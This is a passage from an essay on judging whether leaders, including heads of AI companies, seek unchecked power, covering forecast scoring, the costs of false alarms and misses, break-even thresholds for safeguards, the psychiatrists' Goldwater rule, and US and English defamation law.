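| Amodei will take back control from the trust | By the end of 2028, Anthropic's shareholders reduce the share of directors that the trust can elect |
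| Trump will not leave | In November 2028, his name is on at least one state's ballot for president or vice president |

The forecaster gives each prediction a probability. A common way to score that probability is to square the difference between it and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. A forecast of 20 percent scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does.

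Suppose that 10 of 20 presidents try to outstay their terms. A forecaster who says 50 percent for every president scores 0.25 on average. A bolder forecaster says 100 percent or 0 percent each time and is right about 14 of the 20. She scores 0.30, which is worse, because the scoring rule heavily penalizes being certain and wrong. If she had said 80 percent or 20 percent instead, she would have scored 0.22.

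These scores measure how well a forecaster predicts conduct, which can differ from what a leader wants. A leader may want unchecked control and fail to get it, or the trust may lose power because investors insisted on it. Still, a forecaster who has repeatedly beaten the base rate deserves more confidence than one who has only sounded convincing.

### The costs of being wrong

Outsiders can raise a false alarm or miss a real ambition for power. A false alarm damages the reputation of someone who would have accepted limits. It may also frighten him into making himself harder to remove, or give a rival an excuse to seek control. For example, if OpenAI's founders misjudged Hassabis, their false alarm added a competitor to the race.

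Failing to recognize a leader's ambition for power lets that leader concentrate power, which by definition others can no longer take back, so they may have no chance to correct the mistake.

How sure we need to be depends on what we plan to do. A measure is worth taking if the probability that the leader is ambitious, multiplied by the harm the measure would then prevent, is greater than the probability that he isn't, multiplied by the harm it would then cause. The break-even probability is the harm caused divided by the sum of the two harms. Here it is for three measures, with invented values:

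| Measure | Harm caused if he is unambitious | Harm prevented if he is ambitious | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a second person to approve and log his use of the company's strongest AI | 1 | 99 | 1 percent |
| Commission an independent inquiry into him | 10 | 40 | 20 percent |
| Publicly accuse him of seeking unchecked control | 60 | 40 | 60 percent |

The approval rule is worth having even at the 5 percent base rate, before we know anything about the leader, and a company can apply it to every executive without accusing anyone. Accusing the leader isn't justified even at 32 percent. Double counting matters most in deciding whether to start an inquiry. A board that thought it had three independent sources would estimate 32 percent and start one, but if it traced them all to one informant, it would stay at 14 percent and wait.

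If a miss might be catastrophic, that is a much clearer reason for safeguards that bind everybody than for accusations. An accusation may do little to stop an ambitious leader, and it may help another one. Anyone who counts the catastrophe as a harm of a miss therefore also has to count the chance that a false alarm causes it, so putting the harm of a miss at a million doesn't by itself justify accusing people on the slightest suspicion.

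### Psychiatrists and the Goldwater rule

In 1964 the magazine *Fact* asked more than 12,000 American psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for the office. According to Healio's *APA reaffirms ethics of Goldwater Rule* (2017), 2,417 replied and 1,189 of them said he was unfit. Their agreement is not overwhelming evidence, because they had not examined him and were mostly judging the same public image. They were also less than a tenth of the psychiatrists the magazine had asked.

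Goldwater sued for libel, and in 1968 a jury awarded him one dollar in compensation and $75,000 in punitive damages. An appeal court upheld the verdict. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association adopted what became known as the Goldwater rule, which lets members discuss psychiatric issues in general but bars them from offering a professional opinion about a public figure unless they have examined the person and have proper authorisation.

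The argument revived after Trump took office. In March 2017 the American Psychiatric Association's ethics committee issued an opinion, which the association's *APA Remains Committed to Supporting Goldwater Rule* (2017) presented as a clarification. MDedge, a medical news site, reported that critics called it an expansion. The critics argued that psychiatrists may describe a politician in psychological terms as long as they don't diagnose him, and that they have a duty to warn the public about a dangerous one. Psychiatric News' *As Another Election Looms, the Goldwater Rule Remains Relevant as Ever* replied that the 1973 text never mentioned diagnosis and already covered any "professional opinion". The defenders have the better argument about the wording.

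Whether the rule is a good one is harder to settle. An article from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law complained that the association's president had called breaking it unethical without explaining why. *Session on Goldwater Rule Elicits Diverse Reactions From Participants* (Psychiatric News, 2017) reports that Post, who had profiled Saddam Hussein for Congress without examining him, called the rule "a masterpiece of contradictions" at a debate that year. The strongest argument for the rule is that the public may mistake a psychiatrist's guess for a medical finding. The case for a duty to warn is weaker when the psychiatrist knows only what any voter can see on television.

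The rule binds only the association's members, and other professions set their own standards. It does not stop a journalist or director from reporting that a leader demanded a clause under which only he could remove himself, and they can explain why that matters without a diagnosis.

### What defamation law demands

In the United States, a public official who sues for defamation has to prove that the statement was false and that the publisher acted with "actual malice", meaning it knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The Supreme Court set this standard in *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964 and extended it to other public figures in 1967. The heads of the largest AI companies would almost certainly count as public figures. Goldwater met the standard, partly because there was evidence that *Fact* had decided to attack his mental health before doing its research.

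American courts usually protect an opinion if the writer gives the facts behind it and those facts are true. "He asked for four of the seven board seats, so I think he wanted control" is fairly safe. "He has secretly made the company's AI loyal to himself" is a claim of fact, and adding "I think" would not protect it. Giving an honest probability doesn't remove the risk either, because readers may still infer from "32 percent likely" that the writer has damaging facts she hasn't disclosed.

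English law is harder on publishers. The person suing must show serious harm to his reputation, but the publisher must then prove that the statement was true or establish another defence, such as honest opinion or a reasonable belief that publishing was in the public interest.

In both countries, a newspaper that repeats someone else's accusation can generally be liable as if it had made the accusation itself, but fair and accurate reports of court proceedings are an important exception. Once a witness has repeated an informant's claim in court, the claim is therefore much safer to print, and more outlets will print it, even if nobody has found new evidence that it is true.
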